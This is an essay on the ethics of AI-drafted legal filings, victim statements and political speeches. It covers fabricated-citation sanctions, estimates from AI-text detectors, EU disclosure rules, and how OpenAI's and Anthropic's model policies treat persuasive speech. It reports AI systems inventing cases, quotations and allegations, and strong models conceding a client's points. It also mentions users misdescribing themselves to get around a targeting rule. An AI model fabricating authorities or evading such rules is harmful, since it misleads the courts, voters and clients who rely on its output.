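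Omitting law is different. If the other side has missed a binding precedent that goes against Cole, his lawyer must tell the judge about it, though she can then argue that it doesn't apply. Under the comments published by the Nebraska Judicial Branch, a lawyer who bases an argument on an account of the law she knows is false is being dishonest toward the court, but she doesn't have to give a "disinterested exposition of the law".

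Third, she asks for a sentence saying that Cole was driving at 28. No lawyer may say this, and an assistant that has the transcript should refuse to write it. If she had typed in the notes herself and put 28, the assistant could not have known the figure was false, and only she would have been lying.

Now suppose that Cole's brother reads the paragraph about the bus driver, word for word, at a dinner to raise money for legal costs. None of the guests attended the trial, and nobody at the dinner will mention the recorder. The omission was fair in court, but here it deceives the guests, who give money to a man they think drove carefully.

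### A victim's statement written to make a judge weep

The expectation of one-sided argument excuses advocates but not witnesses, as the Court of Appeal in England made clear in September 2026 in *R v Jerome Gibson*. *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) describes how a police officer uploaded a victim's interview to Microsoft's Copilot and asked for a victim personal statement (VPS) to be used at sentencing. He quoted the sentencing guideline and asked for "the highest sentence and the most tear-jerking VPS".

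The statement drew on what the victim had said, but the court thought it read like advocacy. The sentencing judge had noticed this and relied on only a few facts from her interview, including that the attacker wore a balaclava. The Court of Appeal therefore found that the statement hadn't lengthened the 44-month sentence. It still called the officer's conduct "deplorable" and said that no statement prepared this way should ever be used in a criminal case.

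Police officers and lawyers often write witness statements, which Dolan and Hill explain is proper if the content is the witness's own uninfluenced evidence and the witness reads and adopts it. The officer's mistake was to tell Copilot what effect the statement should have on the judge and let it choose the words. In October 2026 the Civil Justice Council, an advisory body, recommended that witnesses of fact in civil cases declare that AI had not generated or influenced their statements, according to Закон і Бізнес's *Поліцейський з Англії попросив ШІ написати показання так, щоб суддя заплакав* (2026). The Arizona statement in Christopher Pelkey's name would not have met that standard, though its audience knew what it was hearing.

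### Who answers for the text

Courts deal with ghostwriters by making the person who signs or speaks responsible for the words. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer, or a party without one, to sign every paper filed in a federal civil case. Whoever presents the paper certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it, and that its factual claims have evidence behind them or are likely to. Anyone who later argues from the paper in court takes on the same duty, including a lawyer using a colleague's brief.

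Model Rule 3.3, on candor, covers what lawyers say aloud as well as what they file. It forbids a lawyer to make statements she knows are false, and requires her to correct any significant false statement she made by mistake. A lawyer who unknowingly repeats something an assistant made up hasn't broken that ban, but she may well have broken Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure by failing to check it.

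The bar association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies these existing duties to generative AI. Under the opinion, as quoted by the legal data company Vaquill (2026), how much checking a lawyer must do depends on "the GAI tool and the specific task", and managers must set clear policies for their firms.

In September 2025, Texas judge Maya Guerra Gamble told a lawyer who blamed AI for bogus quotations, "I'm pinning my sanctions on your signature" (Bloomberg Law, *Texas Judge Hints at Sanctions Over Attorney’s AI Mistakes*, 2025). But judges consider more than who signed. In a Delaware federal case, a magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but sanctioned only two (Law360, *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*). The third, the local counsel, had received the filing at the last minute and still took responsibility for its errors.

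### Ghostwriting for people without lawyers

Many people who can't afford a lawyer for a whole case pay one to write a single document, which they then sign and file as their own. The American Bar Association (ABA) used to oppose this practice, but its *Undisclosed Legal Assistance to Pro Se Litigants* (Formal Opinion 07-446, 2007) allows lawyers to help pro se (self-represented) litigants without telling the court. The ABA reasoned that if the help is good, the judge will see that a lawyer was involved, and if it is bad, the litigant has gained no unfair advantage.

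Courts have been less welcoming. Slomowitz (2014) reports that courts that acknowledge ghostwriting "take a dim view" of it, partly because lawyers owe the court candor. Judges read unrepresented litigants' papers leniently, so a litigant with a hidden lawyer could get both expert drafting and that leniency. The New York City bar's ethics committee made this objection in 1987, and New York Legal Ethics' *Ethics of Ghost Lawyering* reports that the committee wanted such papers marked "Prepared by Counsel". Federal appeals courts have split. The Tenth Circuit treated undisclosed ghostwriting as misconduct in *Duran v. Carris* (2001), while the Second Circuit later declined to discipline a New York lawyer, Fengling Liu, for it.

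The bar association has the better argument about lawyers, who remain bound by professional rules when they work unseen. The argument is much weaker for AI, because it assumes that a judge can infer from a polished document that a trained person worked on it. An AI assistant can write a polished but unreliable document, and the person who signs it may be unable to tell. Disclosing that AI helped with the drafting would at least give the judge a reason to check the citations.

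### Invented citations

The best-known failure of this system began with an injury claim against the airline Avianca. Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, used ChatGPT to research a brief opposing Avianca's motion to dismiss. He wasn't admitted to practice in that federal court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief. LoDuca didn't check the cases it cited, and at least six of them did not exist. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the two men stood by the cases when Avianca's lawyers and the judge asked about them, and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up.

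On June 22, 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith. He ordered them and their firm to pay $5,000 and to write to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. Appeals courts now quote a line from his ruling in *Mata v. Avianca*, "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'", which refers to the wording of Rule 11. Castel held Schwartz responsible even though LoDuca had signed the filing, and he did not let LoDuca shift the blame to Schwartz.

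Since April 2025, Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has kept a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on material invented by AI. It contained 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves, but *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) counts more than 800 that involve lawyers. In England and Wales, journalists found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools, according to *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). In one, a barrister in a $21 million dispute relied on a ruling that a senior judge had never given.

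Penalties in 2026 depended heavily on what lawyers did after someone caught the error. Vaquill cites *Fletcher v. Experian*, in which the Fifth Circuit imposed a $2,500 penalty in February and said it would probably have been more lenient had the lawyer been more forthcoming. In June the Ninth Circuit fined two lawyers $2,500 each in *Lnu v. Blanche* and suspended them from practicing before it for six months. The largest penalty against an American lawyer in the database is about $110,000, from an Oregon case in which the judge found a cover-up, and the median is $3,000.

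Courts have begun to change their rules as well as punish offenders. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a state rule change that requires filers to verify that their legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The Fifth Circuit considered a certificate about AI for all filings but decided against it.

### Whether sanctions have reduced the problem

Sanctions did not stop lawyers from filing invented citations in the two years after *Mata*. In Vaquill's count of the database, American cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in 2026 as of October 12. Some of the increase must come from lawyers using AI more, and some from Charlotin and others looking harder for cases. Nobody knows the total number of AI-assisted filings, so the figures don't show whether the average lawyer became more or less careful.

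The overall number of cases has fallen during 2026. Charlotin's database lists 462 from the first quarter, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 so far from the fourth, which would end with about 200 at that rate. The drop is probably smaller than it looks, because some decisions reach the database late. The database grew by 150 cases between October 10 and November 23, but only 117 of its cases are from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were apparently older.

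Charlotin told Robert that the decline is largely due to better AI models and tools. That seems more likely than deterrence, since fines for invented citations had been in the news for three years before the numbers fell. If fear of punishment were the main cause, cases should be falling faster among lawyers, who can lose their licenses, than among people representing themselves, but the quarterly totals don't separate the two groups.

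Some of the errors may only have become harder to spot. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the Fifth Circuit's observation that the problem now often involves "false quotes or statements of la[w]" rather than nonexistent cases. In the Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd*, opponents told the court that a brief contained fabricated quotations. The lawyer responsible, who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, filed a correction the next day. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the correction removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases in place. The lawyer had to pay $2,500 himself.

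Software can confirm in seconds that a case exists, but someone has to read it to see whether it supports the argument. Hicks also describes tests in which the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client didn't need to give up, which no citation checker would catch. In court, opposing lawyers have a reason to do the reading, and a judge may make the offender pay for it. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York federal judge ended one lawyer's case over false AI citations and ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had exposed them.

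## Political speeches and what the audience is owed

Voters have less protection than a jury when someone sets out to persuade them, so more depends on the speaker. People who complain about a ghostwritten political speech may be objecting that it is false, that it gives no reasons, that the speaker doesn't mean it, or that someone else wrote it. A speech can deserve any one of these complaints without the others.

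Suppose a candidate for mayor reads this aloud at a bus depot:

> Two years ago the city raised the bus fare to three dollars. Since then one rider in five has stopped taking the bus, and the system loses more money than before. I will bring the fare back to two dollars in my first budget.

An assistant wrote all of it, and she doesn't mention that.

### True statements

The candidate owes the crowd an accurate ridership figure, whoever wrote the sentence. Voters make allowances for politicians, but mostly for boasts and predictions. They hear "the greatest city in the country" as enthusiasm and "one rider in five" as a count. She can't guarantee that every number is right, but she can take reasonable care beforehand and correct a mistake afterwards, which is roughly what courts ask of a lawyer who signs a brief.

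Speakers who tell the audience about a ghostwriter still need to check the speech. On December 20, 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT came out, the Conservative MP Luke Evans read the House of Commons a speech that quoted Winston Churchill as saying "Success is not final, failure is not fatal". In the transcript, Parallel Parliament's *Christmas Adjournment Debate* (2022), a Labour member asks whether Evans or artificial intelligence wrote the speech, and Evans explains that ChatGPT put it together. But researchers have never found the quotation in anything Churchill said or wrote.

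### Reasons the audience can assess

A speaker who asks for people's votes owes them information they can use to decide. The bus speech meets this obligation reasonably well. A skeptical listener can ask whether riders left because of the fare or because they now work from home. If the candidate had promised only "affordable transit for all our communities", listeners would have had no specific claim to question, even though she would have said nothing false.

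AI drafts may make this kind of emptiness more common. For *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Nicholas Decker ran speeches and bills from two Congresses through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. The speeches it flagged as AI-written were wordier, used "we" more than "I", and referred less to particular bills "or to anything specific at all". AI drafts don't have to be vague, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that models filled their arguments with checkable claims when told to use evidence. Congressional staff may also be choosing AI for the speeches that never needed much content, such as tributes to retiring constituents.

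A listener can assess the argument about fares without knowing about the ghostwriter, because its quality doesn't depend on who wrote it. It also doesn't depend much on whether the argument is the candidate's real reason. If she wants lower fares mainly because the drivers' union pays for her campaign, the case for lower fares is no weaker, but voters have less reason to expect her to keep the promise if the union changes its mind.

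### A speaker who will answer for the words

Voters use speeches to predict how a candidate will act in office, including on problems that nobody mentioned during the campaign. A promise such as "I will bring the fare back to two dollars" helps them only if the candidate has decided to do it. If she first saw the sentence when she arrived at the depot to give the speech, voters can learn almost nothing from it about her budget.

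Political speakers need less private conviction than preachers do. A British cabinet minister has to publicly defend decisions she may have argued against in private, and most people who follow politics understand this. She can honestly promise a fare cut she dislikes, as long as she will carry it out and take questions about it, but she can't honestly say she has always believed in it.

Some human ghostwriting fails this test. Dale Smith, a journalist in Canada's parliamentary press gallery, complains that MPs rely on talking points from their leaders' offices. Backbenchers can also read out speeches civil servants have written about government bills. Smith (2026), in *MPs increasingly relying on digital asbestos* ("digital asbestos" is his name for AI), calls this "absolutely scandalous" and would ban prepared speeches altogether. An MP who reads a civil servant's text may be no readier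 to defend it than Bill Oliver was to defend his. In his speech on June 9, 2026, which lasted about 34 minutes by the timings in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1607*, Oliver read out two passages that seem to have been leftover AI instructions.

An assistant's own political leanings could also mislead voters about the speaker. Decker found that AI-written speeches were more socially progressive than other speeches by members of the same party, by about 30 percent of the gap between the parties. He used Claude, an AI model, to score the texts, and he suspects that the difference comes partly from the models' writing style and partly from which texts members choose to have AI write. If some of the difference is a real political shift, a conservative who accepts drafts without much thought will sound slightly more liberal than her voting record suggests.

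*Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), a Washington Post report carried by the Philadelphia Inquirer, draws on interviews with more than two dozen lawmakers and staff members. It contrasts chatbots with speechwriters, who can be summoned or fired. This difference matters more inside an office than to voters, who could never fire a senator's speechwriter but can still vote out the senator. An office that uses a chatbot instead of a speechwriter loses a colleague who might have refused to write a misleading line.

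### Bormann's charge of deception

Scholars of rhetoric have long disputed whether speakers also owe listeners the truth about who wrote the words. Ernest Bormann argued in "Ethics of Ghostwritten Speeches" (1961) that ghostwriting is deceptive and therefore unethical. He was concerned that listeners treat a speech as a sample of the speaker's mind and ability. If someone else wrote it, they credit the speaker with that writer's thinking, and a speaker who lets them do so deceives them even if every statement in the speech is true.

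Voters have good reason to want such a sample, because they are hiring someone whose judgment will affect them, but writing ability is a small part of what they need to judge. The Spokesman-Review's *Uncredited speeches sanction deception*, an opinion piece, begins with the columnist's 1972 job at a company that sold term papers to students. The comparison with speechwriting is less damaging than it looks, because a professor assigns a paper to find out what the student can do alone, whereas presidents and mayors do hardly anything alone. Franklin Roosevelt's handling of a dozen drafts by several writers was a fair test of skills his job required.

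Bormann's charge is stronger when listeners use the speech to test the speaker. A first-time candidate with no record may have little other evidence of her judgment to offer, and a debate answer that looks unscripted is supposed to show how she thinks. A candidate who reads out an assistant's answer in a debate is much closer to the student who bought a paper.

The argument resumed in 1984, when the journal *Communication Education* published Franklyn Haiman's "Ghostwriting and the Cult of Leadership", with responses from Bormann and J. Jeffery Auer. The phrase "cult of leadership" suggests a harm to the public as well as to the individual listener. If people credit one leader with the eloquence of a whole staff, they may expect more of leaders than any person can deliver and defer to them more than they should.

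One way to avoid that problem is to stop thinking of speeches as one person's work. In *Ghostbusting*, Seeger (1985) wanted to rid the debate of what he called the "great man spirit". Communication scholars had by then debated for more than twenty years whether ghostwriting was ethical. *Ghostwritten speeches*, an article from 1987, criticized this question as too narrow and proposed studying how speaker and writer work together. That relationship also matters ethically, because a politician who argues with her speechwriter for a week has put much of her own thinking into the speech.

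### Whether everyone knows

The standard reply to Bormann is that nobody is deceived because everyone knows politicians have speechwriters. WORLD's *I was a ghost*, by a former ghostwriter for executives at Du Pont, makes the same defense of corporate speeches: "No deception, no foul." But the writer doubts that it applies to the heads of large Christian ministries, whose followers assume such articulate people do their own writing. The defense therefore depends on what a particular audience believes.

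Some people think delivery also matters. The media blogger Dan Kennedy was less troubled by speechwriters than by candidates who put their names to newspaper articles they may never have seen. He argued, in a passage quoted in Pro Rhetoric's *Is there an ethical distinction between ghostwriting and speechwriting?*, that a candidate at least has to say the words of a speech. Oliver's speech shows that having to say the words can guarantee very little.

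It is common knowledge that politicians use speechwriters, but that knowledge may not extend to AI. A listener who assumes that the candidate has a speechwriter will probably imagine someone who knows her views, works for her and has talked to her about buses. None of this is true of a general-purpose assistant that received a two-line request. Although the listener is right that the candidate had help, he overestimates how much of her thinking went into the speech.

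Political insiders seem to expect AI use. After an aide to the Florida congresswoman Anna Paulina Luna pasted "Claude responded:" into the public summary of an amendment, Luna wrote, "Most staff use it." Amber Hulse, a South Dakota state senator who uses AI for her own speeches, told the Post that she can recognize AI-written ones by ear on the floor. In Britain, the Labour MP Mike Reader told PoliticsHome that his team plays "ChatGPT Bingo" during debates. Ordinary listeners may be less suspicious. The University of Michigan experiments showed that most people who read a personal message don't consider whether AI wrote it unless someone brings up the possibility.

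Listeners can know that some politicians use AI without knowing that a particular one did. If AI wrote one speech in ten, a listener who always assumed a human wrote it would be right nine times out of ten. That assumption would be sensible, and the politician who used AI would benefit from it. The defense that audiences already know about AI use would work much better if AI wrote nine speeches in ten.

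The candidate at the depot therefore doesn't necessarily have to announce that she didn't write the speech, but she shouldn't say or imply that she did, and she should answer truthfully if a reporter asks. If people are judging her by the writing itself, she should tell them without being asked. For an ordinary speech about bus fares, an accurate ridership figure is more useful to her listeners than the name of the software.

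### How much politicians use AI

The first politicians to read out AI-written speeches did it to make a point. Evans, Jake Auchincloss and the Danish prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, all disclosed the AI's role. On May 31, 2023, Frederiksen read parliament a passage by ChatGPT and then told members that no human had written it. Auchincloss's office has since built a bot and given it everything he has published, but he doesn't use it to write speeches, according to VTDigger's *Lawmakers on Capitol Hill are learning to love AI* (2026).

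Later users have mostly kept quiet, so researchers have to estimate their number from the texts. The best-known estimate is The Economist's, of one word in ten for British parliamentary debates. Smith reports that the same analysis put Canada's House of Commons at about one word in five, level with Australia, and the House of Lords above the British Commons. He thinks the Canadian figure looks high, because Canadian MPs recite so many stock phrases that software could mistake their speeches for machine-written text. But Wilson (2026) reports in *Should MPs be using AI in the House of Commons?* that some of the MPs admit to using AI frequently.

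| Analysis | Texts | Share flagged as AI | Check on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen | 300 contributions to the Welsh parliament since ChatGPT's release | 14.3%, wholly or partly | 0 of 300 earlier contributions flagged |
| Decker | Floor speeches in the US Congress | About 3%, largely | Relies on Pangram's reputation for accuracy |
| Gillham | 8,050 floor remarks in the US Congress, January to August 2026 | 12.2% | None published |
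| Suvanto and colleagues, whole texts | British written statements, 2026 | 2.1% | 0.13% of 2021 texts flagged |
| Suvanto and colleagues, any paragraph | The same statements | 15.5% | 2.4% of 2021 texts flagged |
| Suvanto and colleagues, whole texts | Swedish motions, 2025–26 session | 6.5% | 0.03% of 2021–22 texts flagged |

*If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Lies* (Allen, 2026) has the cleanest test for speeches. Allen matched each recent contribution to the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, with one of similar length and type from before ChatGPT, and ran both through Pangram, an AI-text detector. Pangram flagged none of the 300 older texts, so its false-positive rate is probably below 1 percent. At that rate, false positives would account for at most 3 of the 43 recent contributions it flagged. The share flagged rose from 1 percent in 2024–25 to 15 percent in early 2026 and 27 percent after that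 year's election.

In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) built a detector that adds up scores for words and word pairs more typical of people or of AI. They trained it on 1,400 older texts from each country and on AI rewrites of those texts. They chose written documents because transcripts of speech contain traces of spontaneity that are hard to imitate, so their figures don't directly measure speeches. The share of British statements counted as AI-generated in 2026 is 2.1 percent if the detector has to flag the whole statement, but 15.5 percent if one flagged paragraph is enough. The stricter method probably misses documents in which AI wrote only a section, while the looser one has more chances to flag a document wrongly.

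The two American estimates are far apart. Gillham (2026), in *Likely AI Language Surged Across the Congressional Record*, used a detector his company sells and counted a remark as AI if the detector's confidence was at least 50 percent. Decker's 3 percent covers only speeches written largely by AI, and it roughly doubles if partly assisted speeches are included. His collection also goes back to January 2023, when few members used AI.

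Gillham gives no error rate, but his data help to limit it. The share that a detector flags is:

share flagged = (AI share × AI speeches caught) + (human share × false alarms)

In 2025 his detector flagged only 3.1 percent of Senate remarks, so its false-alarm rate there can't have been much higher than that, even if humans wrote every one. If the false-alarm rate in the House is under the same limit, and the detector catches 90 percent of AI speeches, the true share of AI speeches in Congress in 2026 was about 10 to 14 percent. House speeches may be more formulaic, which would lower the estimate. A constant error rate wouldn't explain why the share flagged rose from 8.4 percent in 2025.

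Detectors are much less reliable when used to accuse one person over one speech. Suppose AI wrote 10 percent of speeches, and a detector catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 3 percent of the rest. Out of 1,000 speeches, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 27, so nearly a quarter of the flagged speeches would have been written by humans. Many flagged speeches by the same politician are better evidence, unless that politician talks in stock phrases. Gillham left the names out of his ranking of members, but The Economist identified the British MP who, by its calculation, used AI most, according to Jutarnji list.

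Phrases that ChatGPT favors are even weaker evidence that it wrote a speech. The Conservative MP Tom Tugendhat cited "I rise to speak" as a sign of ChatGPT, according to The Independent's *Labour MPs accused of using ChatGPT to write speeches*. PoliticsHome found the phrase 601 times in Parliament's records for roughly the first eight months of 2025, compared with 131 in the same months of 2024. But members had already used it 227 times in those months of 2023, and an election shortened the 2024 session. The rise suggests that AI use is spreading, but we can't tell from it which members used AI.

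### Labels, trust and the incentive to stay silent

Telling readers that AI wrote a message seems to do little to make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues told some readers that AI had written a policy message, told others that a human had, and told the rest nothing. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 points on average. Almost 95 percent of people who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how far readers changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they meant to share it.

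In other experiments, labeling a source as AI has made people think less of it or its arguments. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes one in which people found arguments labeled as AI-written significantly less persuasive than identical arguments labeled as human-written, especially when the supposed human was an expert. In another, people thought the source less competent after learning that it was AI, but they rated its advice just as highly and were as willing to use it.

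That last result may explain much of the disagreement. Readers can separate an argument from its source, so an AI label may not weaken the argument but still reduce trust in the person who used AI. In thirteen experiments, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann (2025) found that people who admitted using AI for work such as grading or graphic design lost trust, and people exposed by somebody else lost even more. The University of Kent's experiments with love letters and wedding vows suggest something similar.

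A politician has more to lose from this than the anonymous author of a policy message, because she is asking for trust as well as agreement. Suvanto and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of British respondents did not support parliamentarians using AI assistants. The survey was about parliamentary decision-making, so some of them might accept an AI-drafted speech. In *The Slop Gap*, Davey (2026) thinks the public holds politicians to a stricter standard than everyone else, and points out that news sites running stories about MPs' use of AI offer readers AI summaries of the same stories.

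Suppose a candidate would lose two points of support by admitting that AI wrote a speech, and three by hiding it and being caught. Staying quiet then loses less support on average unless the chance of being caught is above two in three. These numbers are invented, but the real chance is low because detectors can't prove that AI wrote a particular speech. Even a politician who would prefer everyone to be open therefore has a reason not to go first.

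Most politicians behave as this calculation predicts. Suvanto and colleagues searched thousands of British and Swedish texts for words such as "ChatGPT" and "chatbot" and found no admission of AI use. Among 21,388 remarks in Congress, Gillham found two senators who mentioned using AI, but neither said that it had drafted the speech. One of them, Marsha Blackburn, was complaining that a Google model had made up an allegation about her. Evans, Auchincloss and Frederiksen avoided most of the penalty for disclosure because the use of AI was the point of their speeches, so nobody could suspect them of hoping to hide it.

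Rules that apply to everyone could change the incentive, since a politician who discloses would no longer stand out. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an international organization of parliaments, recommends that parliaments label AI-assisted documents with the tool and version used, but its guidelines aren't binding. The House and Senate leave most decisions to individual offices, and nobody the Post interviewed knew of a staff member disciplined for breaking AI rules. Senator Elissa Slotkin's office has gone further than most. Her staff can use AI for help with their work but not to generate final products such as floor speeches, and her office holds unannounced spot checks. Her rule reduces the need to disclose and is easier to enforce than a Senate-wide rule because she can ask her own staff how they wrote something.

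### Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act

The European Union has a binding disclosure rule, but it fits written texts much better than speeches. Article 50(4) of the AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026, requires people and organizations that use AI professionally to disclose when AI has generated or altered text that they publish to inform the public "on matters of public interest". Violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or, for companies, 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

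Under European Commission guidelines (2026), a text counts as published if a fairly large and indefinite number of unrelated "potential readers" can see it. Informing the public includes communicating opinions as well as facts, and matters of public interest include politics. The Commission approved the content of the guidelines in July 2026, to take effect after formal adoption in all the EU's languages, according to a Commission communication (2026).

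On the most natural reading, a live speech falls outside this rule, because a speaker talking to people in a hall hasn't published a text. Another part of Article 50(4) covers AI-generated images, audio and video that could pass as real. The Commission's examples include an AI-generated video of someone resembling a politician giving a speech. A politician speaking in her own voice produces no artificial audio, even if AI wrote every word. A court could still read the rule more broadly, since it is meant to protect the public from being misled about what they are told.

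The position changes if the politician's office posts the speech on its website. If the bus-fare candidate were running for mayor of a European city, her posted text would plainly concern politics, and her campaign would have to label it unless it qualified for an exemption. To qualify, first, either a person with relevant knowledge must review the substance of the text or an editor must exercise real control over it. Second, someone must hold editorial responsibility for publishing it. The Commission also says that whoever holds that responsibility should be publicly identified, with contact details.

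The review has to include fact-checking. An aide who knows about transit and checks the ridership figure would probably satisfy the condition, but one who only corrects the spelling would not. The campaign would lose the exemption if an AI assistant then substantially reworked the approved text. The law firm Stephenson Harwood gives clients the same warning about AI changes after sign-off.

In effect, the law lets a publisher choose between telling readers that AI wrote a text and taking responsibility for the text. That choice makes sense for a posted speech about bus fares, because readers gain more from a checked figure than from a label on an unchecked one. It wouldn't satisfy Bormann, because a carefully reviewed draft can still make the candidate seem a better thinker than she is.

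Swedish motions are a simpler case than speeches because parliament publishes them as text. In Chalmers University of Technology's *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions*, Minerva Suvanto says the new rules may lead politicians to reconsider how they report their use of AI, though she finds the regulation rather vague. Even if every politician complied, few motions might be labelled, and readers could not tell whether an unlabelled motion was written entirely by a person or drafted by AI and carefully checked.

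## How AI developers' policies treat speech that a person will deliver

AI developers publish two kinds of rules relevant to ghostwritten speeches. A usage policy sets out what customers may do with a company's product, and the company can close the accounts of people who break the rules. A separate document, which OpenAI calls its Model Spec and Anthropic calls its constitution, describes how the model should respond to requests. A model can assess the wording of a speech, but it usually doesn't have information about how many other messages the same campaign is producing. The company can look for that in an account's activity.

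### OpenAI's campaign rules

OpenAI prohibits using its products for political campaigning, which it defines as creating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Ordinary speechwriting falls outside that definition. *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, an OpenAI help page for customers, permits help with drafting or editing "remarks that will be delivered by a person", such as speeches, scripts and talking points.

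OpenAI's prohibited uses include campaign emails, texts, robocalls, social media posts and public chatbots. It also bars individualized or segmented campaign messages, "even if a human reviews them before they are sent", and any use of its tools to decide which voter gets which message. These rules apply equally to official campaigns and to volunteers with ChatGPT accounts.

OpenAI's rules make more sense as a limit on quantity than as a way to ensure that a person approves the words, because they prohibit the emails even when a human reviews them. An aide can approve five thousand emails in an afternoon, but a candidate can give only a few speeches a day. OpenAI's stated reason for the ban is that governments and the public need more time to adapt to AI. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated two weeks before the American midterms, kept the ban in place while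 norms for AI in politics develop.

Scripts are harder to classify. If an assistant writes one telephone script for a campaign and 400 volunteers each read it to 50 voters, a person makes every call, but 20,000 people hear the same AI-written words. OpenAI advises campaigns to ask whether they are building a workflow that creates or adapts messages at scale. A single script probably doesn't count as such a workflow, because the assistant writes it only once, but producing a different script for each type of voter probably does.

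The format can also determine how a policy treats a request. A minister may ask ChatGPT for a sermon urging members to vote for a ballot measure. If she then asks it to turn the sermon into an email to the whole congregation, she is asking for a campaign email, even though the argument and audience are the same.

### The Model Spec's rule on political targeting

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's "formal framework for model behavior". The October 2025 version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), forbids content "specifically designed to manipulate the political views of specific individuals or demographic groups". The rule is root-level, so neither users nor the businesses that build on OpenAI's models can override it. The model may write political content for a broad audience as long as the content doesn't exploit the characteristics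 of a particular person or group. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a persuasive speech on why Candidate X is the best choice, and the model writes it. In another, a user asks for a letter that plays on the insecurities of a neighbor, John, to turn John against the mayor. The model declines but offers a persuasive letter that isn't aimed at him.

OpenAI doesn't define manipulation in this rule, and some of the rule's examples involve no obvious trick. One forbidden request is for a letter to persuade 32-year-old Black men to support abortion bans. In practice, the rule comes close to treating targeting as manipulation, which is too broad on the accounts of manipulation discussed earlier. A candidate who explains to retirement home residents how a pension plan would affect their incomes is targeting a demographic group, but she may be completely fair to them.

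The evidence doesn't much support singling out targeting either, since tailoring messages to individuals made little difference in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. The best argument for the rule may be the practical one that a user who wants a targeted message usually has to name the target, so the model can detect the request.

Even this is not foolproof, because users can misdescribe themselves. In OpenAI's example, a 41-year-old father who supports Candidate X asks the model to change his mind. The model should give general arguments for the other candidate without tailoring them to him, since otherwise anyone could get around the rule by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate. A claim such as "this is for a speech I'm giving on Thursday" is just as hard to check. The Model Spec nevertheless tells the model to assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous, and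 never to ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse. OpenAI concedes that the model's behavior can't easily prevent abuses such as spam and scams, because they depend on "how content is used after it is generated".

The rule is looser for editing than for drafting. OpenAI classes targeted political manipulation as "restricted content", which the model may translate or correct when a user supplies it, provided the model adds nothing objectionable. If a speaker wrote a speech that exploited retirees' fears, the model could fix its grammar but not make it more frightening.

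There is also a default against misleading third parties, which would include an audience. Users or developers can override defaults, so they are weaker than root-level rules.

OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec, with a major update on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes how the update reorganizes the spec around five values to help models exercise judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation. Two of the values could help an audience. Minimizing harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), and care includes attending to the people affected and following professional norms. A model that follows professional norms should follow, for example, the rule that a lawyer may not tell the jury she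 believes her witness.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version "philosophically and practically similar" to the previous one. OpenAI's red-line principles, which rule out using its models for targeted or scaled manipulation, are unchanged. The rule on political targeting has therefore probably survived in substance.

### Anthropic's constitution and usage policy

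Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, sets strict honesty rules for Claude, but they apply only to Claude's own sincere assertions. A persuasive essay that a user requests is a performative assertion, so Claude isn't lying when it writes one. Claude is supposed to use the constitution's principles on avoiding harm, rather than its honesty rules, to decide whether to help other people deceive or manipulate.

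Under those principles, Claude weighs the benefits of helping against the possible harm, including how likely and serious the harm is, how many people it would affect and whether they consented. Claude also considers how directly it would contribute, and gives less weight to harm that another person freely chooses to cause than to harm it causes itself. In Anthropic's analogy, a locksmith who breaks into a house is more to blame than one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar, though both may have done something wrong.

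Because Claude usually can't verify who is asking, the constitution recommends imagining that 1,000 different users have sent the same message and choosing the response that would be best overall. Nearly all of the users asking for a eulogy would be mourners who need one, so Claude should help. Claude should decline to write a sermon telling diabetics that faith can replace insulin. Most of the users might never preach it, but if even one did, a listener could die, and the sermon has little value to outweigh that risk.

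Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character. That emphasis lets the constitution cover both wedding toasts and campaign speeches, but users can't look up whether Claude should write a particular speech. Two careful readers could disagree about a slightly misleading sermon, for example.

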